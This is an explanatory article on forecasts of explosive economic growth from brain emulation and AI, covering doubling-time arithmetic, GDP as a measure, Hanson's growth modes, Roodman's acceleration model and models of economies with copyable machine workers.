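# How fast and how far transformative technological change can go, and how the estimates are used in debates on brain emulation and superintelligence

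## What a claim about the speed or limits of change has to specify

Every economy so far has depended on human workers, who take about two decades to raise and train. But a program that could do a person's job could be copied as soon as another computer was free. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to work out how fast an economy or a science would grow once people could copy or build minds, and what would eventually slow or stop that growth.

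The two main routes to such a mind are whole brain emulation and artificial general intelligence (AGI). An emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the internal working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, whether or not it resembles a brain. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially all cognitive work, though it need not have deeper insight. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the most capable person they know thinking sixty times faster and making instant copies of themselves. The classic argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all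 such work could design a still better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

People debating these technologies argue about speed because so much else depends on it. A society can rewrite its laws and learn from early accidents if it has thirty years to absorb machine workers, but mostly cannot if it has one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the time pressure is worst where defenses need physical work and threats do not. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. Speed also affects how much a lead matters, since being six months ahead of a rival is a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every year and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. It can matter, too, which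 technology arrives first. Chan and colleagues worry that models able to help with biological attacks could arrive before adequate safeguards; in debates on emulation, the question is whether anyone will run a human brain as software before someone else builds AGI by other means. Fast change would also bring medical cures sooner, and Chan and colleagues allow that AI could speed up safety research as well.

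### Onset, pace and ceiling

"AI will transform the economy quickly" combines claims about when the change starts (its onset), how fast it proceeds (its pace), and the level at which it must stop (its ceiling). A change could start in 2090 and finish in 2092, or start tomorrow and take two centuries, and either could end with output at twice today's level or a million times that level. Evidence about one of these is often no evidence about the others, but people constantly confuse them.

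One objection to explosive growth is that the Earth is finite. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, accept the premise and ask how soon it matters. By their figures, sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people now use, and towns and cities cover only one or two percent of habitable land. Even if each unit of output always needed as much land and energy as it does now, output could still rise roughly a hundredfold. That rise, equal to 6.6 doublings, would take 233 years at 2% annual growth and less than 18 years at 30%. Both rates are compatible with the same limit. A resource limit slows growth only if it is close to current output, or if scarcity begins to hinder production long before output reaches the limit.

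Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat rapid improvement as evidence of a high limit, since the speed of improvement doesn't determine where it ends. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that discussions of AI improving itself sometimes assume the process would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so reason about a nearly omniscient machine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord lists several reasons it might stall much lower, such as the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or gaps in the available training data.

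A claim also has to specify whether it concerns the onset of rapid change or its pace afterward. 80,000 Hours complains that most arguments against very fast growth are arguments that sufficiently autonomous robot workers will not be possible, and leave open what would follow if they were. This seems a fair description of many skeptics, but not all. Some economists worry about weak links, which are tasks that are necessary for output but improve slowly, and so limit overall output. This objection concerns pace, and it can apply long after the first capable machines arrive.

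An enormous total change also doesn't have to be fast. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of world output rising 10,000-fold over 80 years. The world would be unrecognizable, yet average growth would be about 12% a year, not far above the rates China sustained while catching up with richer countries.

### From growth rates to doubling times

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the continuous growth rate. Published figures usually give an annual rate instead, which is the percentage by which one year's total exceeds the previous year's. An annual rate g, written as a decimal, converts to a continuous rate of ln(1 + g).

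| Growth | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.0198 | 35 years | 349 years |
| 30% a year | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| One doubling a year (100%) | 0.693 | 1 year | 10 years |
| One doubling a month (about 409,500%) | 8.32 | 1 month | 10 months |

The usual mistake in calculating a doubling time is to divide 0.69 by the annual growth rate without first converting it to a continuous rate. The error is negligible at 2% growth, but at 30% the result is 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and at 100% it is about eight months instead of twelve. Another mistake is to read total growth over a period as an annual rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a projection that output will rise 7% over ten years, which is only 0.68% a year.

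A doubling time describes growth at one moment. Under exponential growth it stays constant. Under accelerating growth the growth rate rises, so each doubling is shorter than the last. The next table gives the years elapsed in three cases that all begin with a two-year doubling. In the first case, every doubling takes two years. In the second, the doublings take 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 years, and so on. In the third, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

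| Size, relative to the start | Exponential | Accelerating, with no final date | Accelerating, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 4.17 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 10 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
| About 1 million | 40 | 7.20 | 3.999996 |

The last column ends at year 4, where the formula gives infinity. It follows a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord revisits. In the model, AI does the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Some factor outside the model has to start determining the pace before that date.

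In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a formula of this kind to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. As IBTimes UK reported in *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. From about 1993, population fell behind it as birth rates dropped. The formula had fitted well for decades, but the forecast failed when the mechanism behind population growth changed.

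Growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at a finite date, and the middle column matters because writers often assume otherwise. In the formula economists usually choose, a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power p, and A reaches infinity in finite time whenever p is greater than one. Ord objects that real feedback loops move in steps, because using one AI system to build the next takes time. Ord calls this the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by that date, however large the steps become. If the generation time falls for a while and then bottoms out, and each step multiplies capability by the same factor, growth accelerates and then settles into a steady exponential, perhaps a very fast one. This limits the pace of growth, whereas a ceiling would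 flatten the curve altogether.

The literature uses "explosive growth" to mean either fast growth or accelerating growth. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product. Erdil and Besiroglu adopt the same threshold but require output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Others use the term for a growth rate that rises without bound. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call this a "Type I growth explosion" and use "Type II" for output that becomes infinite in finite time.

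An economy that grew at a steady 35% forever would meet the 30% definition of explosive growth but not the definition that requires acceleration. If growth instead rose by a hundredth of a percentage point each year, without limit, it would meet the acceleration definition at once but take 2,800 years to get from 2% to 30%. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation does make growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because weak links hold output back. The 30% definition is useful because anyone can check it against a statistic, and growth that meets the other definition can be called "accelerating growth".

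### Thinking, research and physical production

A claim about pace also has to say what is speeding up, because thinking, research and physical production can speed up by very different amounts. Thinking here means the amount of cognitive work that minds and machines can do. Research means the rate at which they make discoveries and inventions, and physical production means the rate at which they make goods, machines and buildings.

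If a research project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, staff who think sixty times faster will finish it a little less than twice as fast, because the waiting takes as long as before. To do better, they must shorten the experiments, run more of them at once or learn more from each. Mathematics involves little waiting and drug trials involve a great deal, so faster thinking would not speed up all research equally. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialized materials and comply with regulation.

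Physical production probably starts later and moves more slowly, at least at first. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research institute Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Its guess for the doubling time of robot technology is one to four years. The difference in how fast each can be copied matters even more. A developer that has trained an AI system can run millions of copies at once, but the makers of the first perfect humanoid robot would still be years from building the millionth. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

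These processes also feed each other. Some research has to wait for laboratories to be built, and more factories mean more chips to run AI. It matters which process a person has in mind, because a self-sustaining acceleration of AI software alone could start and end without any new factories, while the rapid growth of robots and factories that build more of themselves would need machines that can do physical work. In the 2023 version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise economic growth dramatically. Automating research would bring that increase sooner, but might not cause it alone.

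### Choosing a yardstick

A claim also has to specify what it counts. Energy use is the natural measure for claims about how far change can go, because it has a clear unit and clear physical limits. It is a poor guide to how well people live, since a wasteful economy can use more energy than an efficient one and provide people with less. The stock of robots suits questions about machines that build machines, and Forethought measures the speed of physical growth by how long that stock takes to double. But a simple count of robots ignores differences in their dexterity.

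Research progress is the hardest of all to measure. Analysts often express it in years of progress at the old pace, as 80,000 Hours does when it describes a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This unit is easy to understand, but someone still has to judge what a normal year would have produced. A doubling time for "AI capability" means little unless its author names the scale, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating an opponent, and that the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

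Most writers avoid these difficulties by using world output, the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Statistical agencies publish it, it covers everything people buy and sell, and estimates of it go back far enough for long-run comparisons, such as the economist Robin Hanson's account of history as a few long periods of steady growth. But it has a flaw that better statistics cannot fix.

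Economists calculate the growth of real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation) by averaging the growth rates of the quantities of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending. If a good takes 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (August 2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, shows that this measure tracks prosperity reliably when everyone has the same tastes and divides a budget in the same proportions however rich they become. These conditions don't hold in practice, since poor people spend a larger share of their money on food than rich people do.

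In Trammell's simplest example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and their supply grows by 1% a year. Food keeps growing as before, but people soon have so much that an extra helping is worth little to them, and spending shifts toward music. GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%, and the doubling time rises from 14 years to 70. Yet everyone has as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and music as well. If the quartets later disappear, people have exactly the goods they would have had if quartets had never been invented, but GDP is lower than it would have been in that case.

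Trammell agrees that higher GDP goes with greater prosperity across countries, and within a country over both short and long periods. In a world with quartets, a country with more food and more music than its neighbor still has a higher GDP and is still better off. But GDP can mislead when we compare possible futures, because one future may contain goods that another never invents. Suppose a fixed number of researchers divide their effort equally among all existing goods, and productivity would grow by 5% a year if there were only one good. With ten goods, productivity in each grows by only 0.5% a year, and so does GDP, although people might much prefer the world with ten.

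The example depends on new goods growing more slowly than old ones, and Trammell concedes that some, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster. But there are also reasons to expect some to grow slowly, since a new product starts out scarce and expensive, and its makers may take time to learn how to produce it in quantity. For example, anyone can now have unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new titles, which are still scarce. The argument shows that GDP and prosperity can grow at different rates. The size of the difference depends on what people in a much richer world would want to buy, and there is very little evidence about that.

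Erdil and Besiroglu thought it unlikely that GDP figures would miss an explosion caused by AI. They noted that revisions to official estimates show little consistent bias, and cited a study in which counting free digital content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. This is a good answer to the worry that statisticians will measure GDP badly, but it does not answer Trammell's argument, because even a flawless statistical agency would report growth of about 1% in the quartet example. Valuing everything at a fixed year's prices does not help either. If the oceans turned into orange juice, output at today's prices would soar, but most people's lives would change little.

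Trammell still considers robots that can produce everything, including more robots, a powerful reason to expect an enormous rise in GDP growth, but he is very uncertain about the forecast. If people do automate everything, the middle half of his range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, holds GDP back permanently before growth has risen more than tenfold. His overall median is a peak about ten times today's rate.

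Slow GDP growth is only weak evidence that technology is advancing slowly, and people may not be doing well even when GDP doubles quickly. GDP may also give no warning of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has said that growth will most likely stay at 5% a year until that suddenly happens. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* records this view among its scenarios. Ordinary growth figures could not distinguish his forecast from a skeptic's. A number of GDP doublings does not describe a physical state either, because two economies can end up with the same goods after different numbers of doublings. Anyone who compares doublings with a limit on energy or land therefore has to say how much of each a unit of output will need. Trammell recommends choosing the measure to fit the question: energy use for how fast civilization consumes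 the resources within its reach, a direct index of welfare for how well people live, and perhaps GDP growth for how fast the world will feel as though it is changing.

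## Extrapolating from the long record of economic growth

One way to estimate how fast an economy could grow is to look at how its growth rate has changed in the past. Over the last 150 years, output per person in the richest countries has risen by a fairly steady 2% a year, but the longer record is much less steady. According to the figures used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, output doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. Growth took 6,400 years to become ten times faster, then only about 500 years to do so again. A third tenfold rise would take it to 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

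Some researchers see a few long periods of steady growth in this record, separated by jumps in the growth rate. Others see a single acceleration lasting at least ten thousand years. Growth could speed up again on either reading, but the two differ greatly in how much warning there would be beforehand.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson worked out the first reading in detail in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). He began with a history of world output by another economist, Brad De Long. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so De Long joined modern output estimates to population estimates that go back much further, and inferred income per person from how fast population was growing. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with two newer ones, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

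He first fitted a sum of exponentials. Each mode grows at its own constant rate, and a fast mode that starts out tiny eventually overtakes the slower ones. In the May 2000 version, four modes fitted with an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. One of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognizable era. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum switches between modes too abruptly to describe the industrial revolution.

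Hanson preferred a second formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination, which joins an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes sharper, and a value close to zero makes it more gradual. With the sharpness adjustable, three modes fitted slightly better than four had before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Value of a |
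|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | 0.094 |

The first row is a comparison from biology, since there was no economy before there were people. The last row differs from the growth rate when Hanson wrote, when world output was doubling about every 15 years. He explained that the shift to industry was so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it.

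He assumed that the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks) by each of the three speed-ups gives new doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The date was harder to estimate. If industry multiplied world output as much as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting growth only from the time each mode became dominant moved those dates to 2067 and 2075. Hanson also refitted the models using only data up to 1900. The CES fit gave almost the same industrial doubling time as before, 6.4 years, but placed the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while the series shows 37-fold growth. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

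The CES formula makes the growth rate at the midpoint of a transition the average of the old and new rates, so world output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. De Long's series includes a correction for better and more varied goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year, but the doubling would still have taken 16 years with that correction added. The forecast that output will eventually double in weeks starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has not moved toward that rate.

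### Why the forecast kept changing

In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 announcement, Hanson gave the next doubling time as between one month and four years. In the December 2000 abstract, he expected it to be "measured in days, not years." In a 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quoted, he wrote that the economy would soon double in a week to a month.

| Version | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
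| June 1998 | One month to four years |
| May 2000, sum of exponentials | 18 days to four years |
| May 2000, CES | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | Days |
| 2008 | A week to a month |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of formula. The sum of exponentials requires the odd 58-year mode, which splits the industrial speed-up into a jump of about fifteenfold and another of about fourfold. If the next jump is as small as the second, a 15-year doubling time falls only to four years. The CES formula merges the two into one 144-fold jump, and it also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15. The move from weeks to days may be mostly a change of unit, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days.

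Hanson's 2008 figures contain an error that is easy to repeat. He started from a doubling time of 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, which gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. His range of a week to a month follows only from the 6.3-year doubling time.

### One continuous acceleration

The rival reading uses a single formula, growth rate = s·yᴮ, where y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is one, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. For any B above zero, growth accelerates and y reaches infinity at a finite date.

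Von Foerster and colleagues fitted this formula to population in 1960. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts their argument that people can communicate and form coalitions to solve problems, so a denser population might grow faster where another species would run short of food. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population and technical change gave economists a more exact mechanism. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so technology improves twice as fast. When most people live near subsistence, better technology supports a larger population instead of making people richer, and the larger population has more ideas. Using population estimates that went back a million years, Kremer put B between 1.0 and 1.2.

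Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off five regions from one another. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. The theory predicts this match, though Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

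Roodman added random shocks to the formula. They arrive continuously and feed into later growth, so a plague or an early invention can shift its timing by centuries. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model gives a B of 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, though Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He suggests that production might still increase enormously, most plausibly through AI, or might collapse if growth destroys the natural resources it depends on.

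The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended a looser version of this view in the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Christiano measures history in doublings of output instead of years. On his account, acceleration happens somewhat randomly, on a timescale set by the current doubling time. Ten thousand years without acceleration mean little if the economy doubles only a few times in that period. Output now doubles about every twenty years, so another acceleration within several decades would not be surprising. He adds that decades of slowing growth also make stagnation more likely than it used to be.

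### How much warning there would be

Roodman's and Hanson's models give different estimates of how long growth in world output would take to rise from 6% to 30% a year. If growth accelerates continuously, the time needed to rise from rate g₁ to rate g₂ is (1/g₁ − 1/g₂)/B, where both are continuous rates. With Roodman's B, the rise would take about 24 years. Under Hanson's formula, if a new growth mode began in which output doubled every 2.3 weeks, the rise would take at most two years if the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, and about a month if it were as sharp as the shift to farming.

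Hanson gave an example of a gradual transition that begins to show in 2041. The growth rate that year is 6% higher than before, which would mean a rise from 3% to about 3.2%, too small to distinguish from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years to 2040.

A new mode would therefore show up late in total output, but it might show up earlier in individual sectors. Hanson expects any new mode to exist on a small scale, already growing at close to its eventual speed, well before it affects the total. For example, the number of scientific journals was doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. In Christiano's similar example for AI, if the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to growth once it made up a tenth of the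 total, and ten points a year or two later. But some sectors are nearly always growing this fast, and almost all of them slow down before they change the whole economy.

### Whether the old data can settle the dispute

Garfinkel examined the premodern figures and found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating before the centuries around the industrial revolution. Many of the figures are little more than guesses. Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the accelerating formula to population before 1700, the plausible values of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady exponential growth (B = 0) and fairly strong acceleration. He puts little weight on this result because the data are so poor.

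Garfinkel also doubts that one formula could describe foragers, farmers and factory workers. Foragers who moved from place to place could not build up much capital, whereas farmers could clear land and breed better crops and animals. Taken literally, Kremer's theory implies that if the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BC had been as numerous as people are today, their economy would soon have grown faster than ours. Garfinkel finds it more natural to think that something changed around the industrial revolution, as most economic historians do.

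Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, when any B above zero is enough to produce runaway growth. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Christiano offered a simple test of whether growth could have been constant throughout the farming era. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much. But the test depends heavily on the estimate of output in AD 1, which Christiano conceded could easily be wrong by enough to matter. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the earlier growth would have been about a hundredfold, which is quite plausible.

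He then fell back on an argument from simplicity. A model with three separate modes has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that growth clearly rose over several centuries after 1500. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also increased the Old World's population in that period, a one-off event that makes the underlying trend harder to see.

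*Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, extends the dispute to the period before farming. Hanson's model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was fully established, without a sudden burst of human creativity 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that already resembled much later ones. These finds count against a sudden burst, but they don't favor separate modes over continuous acceleration, since both predict gradual change in that period.

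The old data are not enough to determine which of the two readings is correct. This uncertainty affects estimates of how suddenly growth would speed up more than estimates of whether it might speed up again.

### The slowdown since 1960

The recent data are much better, and they pose problems for both sides. To test his model, Roodman calculated where each observation fell within the range predicted from the one before. Output was progressively higher in that range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and progressively lower from 1960 onward. Without random shocks, a curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. Actual growth was a little over half that, and using it in the same formula moves the date of infinity to about 2070.

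Population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster and colleagues published their forecast. In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the boom came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Death rates could not keep falling at that pace, and families began having fewer children as more survived.

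Davidson argues that Kremer's mechanism predicts the slowdown. The mechanism requires extra output to lead to a larger population. From about 1880, rising incomes in developed countries went with smaller families, so extra output made people richer instead, and growth there stopped accelerating. This is a good defense of the theory as an account of the past, but it weakens the extrapolation, because it implies that acceleration will not resume unless something else replaces population growth. Davidson thinks AI could do so, but he bases this on models of automated production, not on the historical trend. Without such a substitute, the theory he favors predicts that growth will slow this century as population growth declines.

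Roodman adds that steady growth is hard to explain. In most models, growth stays constant only if the modeler assumes that some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the obvious candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. The steady growth of the last two centuries could therefore be temporary, with either faster or slower growth to follow.

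### Two transitions

Hanson's method relies on only two economic jumps, so its estimate is less certain than the narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks suggests. That range reflects the differences among three past speed-ups, one of which comes from animal brains. If the size of a jump, measured in doublings, follows a normal distribution, the two economic jumps alone give a 90% range for the next doubling time of under a day to about seven months. Even this wider range assumes that there will be another jump of the same kind.

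Davidson draws a more modest conclusion from the same record, in what he calls the ignorance story. Growth has increased greatly over the last ten thousand years, and we don't understand very well why. About 120 years of steady growth is not long enough to rule out another increase. Someone who believes that growth rose in separate jumps would have to explain why they happened before and will not happen again.

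Garfinkel largely agrees. Given two past jumps, he would put the chance of at least one more above 50%. But that chance covers the whole future, so it is little help in estimating the chance in any particular century. The same ignorance leaves room for stagnation, which Davidson considers highly plausible. Davidson's argument is a good reason to reject a forecast that gives explosive growth almost no chance, but we can't use it to determine whether the chance this century is 5% or 50%.

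Experts in one survey that Davidson reviews were far more confident. They all thought there was a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century, and it didn't mention advanced AI.

### Signs of a bad extrapolation

An extrapolation is suspect if its result depends heavily on choices that should matter little. One way to test for this is to compare the dates at which different fitted growth curves reach infinite output. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the date at 2052, give or take ten years, but other fits to similar records give quite different dates.

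| Fit | Date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Hanson's comparison hyperbola, output since 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman, output since 10,000 BC | 2047 |
| The same, output since 1 million BC | 2041 |
| The same, with annual data after 1950 | 2060 |
| Roodman's model, De Long's output series to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman's model, population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

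Two of these dates, 2004 and 2022, passed years ago, and von Foerster's fell in November 2026. Roodman's own date is fairly stable, staying between 2043 and 2050 when he scales the oldest figures up or down by as much as their uncertainty allows. Other results are less reassuring. The fit that begins in 1 million BC gives a 98% chance that humanity would never have taken off. When Roodman models output per person instead, output per person reaches infinity before 6600 BC in the typical run.

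A population figure can also be badly wrong without changing the result. One of Hanson's two replacement estimates gives half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, but Roodman found that the land area and population density assumed in its source imply 9.65 million. The error makes little difference to the hunting mode's doubling time, because the older figures Hanson had discarded give about 206,000 years, close to his 224,000. If the corrected figure were right, however, the population would already have been nearly three times the standard estimate for 25,000 BC, and there would have been no steady growth to extrapolate.

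The number of modes is partly a matter of choice, as the stray 58-year mode shows, and so is the form of growth assumed within each mode. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) finds that productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, with occasional changes in the size of the step. If so, the growth rate declines between those changes, and a forecaster who assumes exponential growth will overestimate future productivity even if no new mode arrives.

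The predicted date of infinite output also depends on where the data end. Slate Star Codex's *1960* claims that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods would have predicted a date around the early 21st century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds more variation. Extrapolating growth from AD 1 to 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. In Roodman's model, the median date is 2031 if the data stop in 2000 and 2047 if they continue to 2019.

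## Modelling an economy whose workers can be copied or built

No economy has ever manufactured its own workers, so past growth rates are a poor guide to how fast an economy that did so would grow. The alternative is to take a standard growth model, in which labor and capital (buildings and equipment) produce output, and drop the assumption that every worker has to be born and raised.

### Growth when labor is a kind of capital

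Suppose an economy saves a fixed share of its output and spends it on new capital. Each year the capital stock gains the saving rate times output, and loses the part that wears out. Dividing both by the size of the stock gives its growth rate:

growth = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Economists usually quote the inverse of this ratio, the capital-output ratio, which is the number of years of output that the capital stock is worth. If an economy saves 20% of its output and has a capital-output ratio of 3 and 5% annual depreciation, its capital grows by 0.20 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or 1.7% a year. With 70% saving, a ratio of 1 and the same depreciation, its capital grows by 65% a year and doubles in under 17 months.

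The formula always describes the growth of capital, but it describes the growth of output only if output rises in proportion to capital. That doesn't happen today because the number of workers hardly changes. In a common version of the model, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, so the capital-output ratio rises from 3 to nearly 5. If 20% of output is saved, growth would stop before capital doubled, when the ratio reached 4 and all saving went to replacing worn-out equipment. Real economies keep growing because the workforce expands and technology improves.

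If machines can do every job, savings can buy workers along with the factories they run. The ratio then doesn't have to rise, and growth can continue at the rate in the formula even without new inventions. But that rate could still be 1.7%. Manufactured workers make growth fast only if they are cheap compared with what they produce, or if people save much more.

Neither change would be enough by itself in this example. Saving 70% with a ratio of 3 gives 18% growth, and saving 20% with a ratio of 1 gives 15%, both well short of explosive growth. To save 70%, people would have to consume 30% of output instead of 80%. For the ratio to fall to 1, the capital stock, which now includes houses and roads that last for decades, would have to produce output equal to its own value each year. The new equipment would also have to last, because if it wore out in about three years, as computer chips may,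 depreciation would be about 33% and growth would fall from 65% to 37%. Studies of self-reproducing factories try to estimate these quantities industry by industry.

### Hanson's supply and demand for capital

People would also have to want to save that much. In Hanson's (1998) model, from *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, investors require a return of about 3% a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person, because people who expect to be richer later are less willing to postpone consumption. Technology determines how many projects can yield such a return. At first, better technology mainly raises the share of resources that people invest, and returns barely change. As that share nears a limit, returns and growth both rise sharply.

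The limit is the fraction of a project's benefits that the investor gets to keep, which Hanson set at 50%, somewhat arbitrarily. With population growing at 1.4% a year, as it was in the 1990s, his equations give total growth of 3.4% when people invest 34% of the world's resources, counting education as investment. Growth is 14% when they invest 45%, and 78% when they invest 49%. (Hanson's own formula for growth per person contains a slip, and actually gives total growth.)

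Hanson doubted that any single invention could push the economy that far. Investors race to be first with the best projects, which uses up most of the extra profit. A new technology therefore has to improve even the worst funded project, which means improving almost everything. Most technologies run into bottlenecks long before that. Free electricity generation, for example, would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers paid for electricity went to delivery.

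Hanson did think that the accumulation of all new technologies might do it by about 2150, when the rising investment share would reach its limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this trend had only three usable data points, and that people might be saving more simply because saving had become safer. Hanson didn't dispute that the extrapolation was problematic. He had also calculated the investment shares from historical growth rates, so they weren't independent evidence about growth.

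### Hanson's machine workers

Workers that can be copied are an obvious candidate for a sufficiently broad technology, since almost every project needs labor. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models them directly. In its model, ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while machine workers replace them. Employers start buying machine workers once they are cheap enough to compete with human wages.

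Hanson gave each input a weight, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Labor's weight is 0.25, ordinary computers' is 0.02 and other capital's is 0.5. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While people do all the work that needs intelligence, growth is

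(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

When machines take over, labor's weight moves to computers and human population growth no longer matters:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

These are continuous rates, so 45% corresponds to an annual rate of 57%. The table gives some variations, and its last two rows apply Hanson's formula to slower progress in computers, a case he did not consider.

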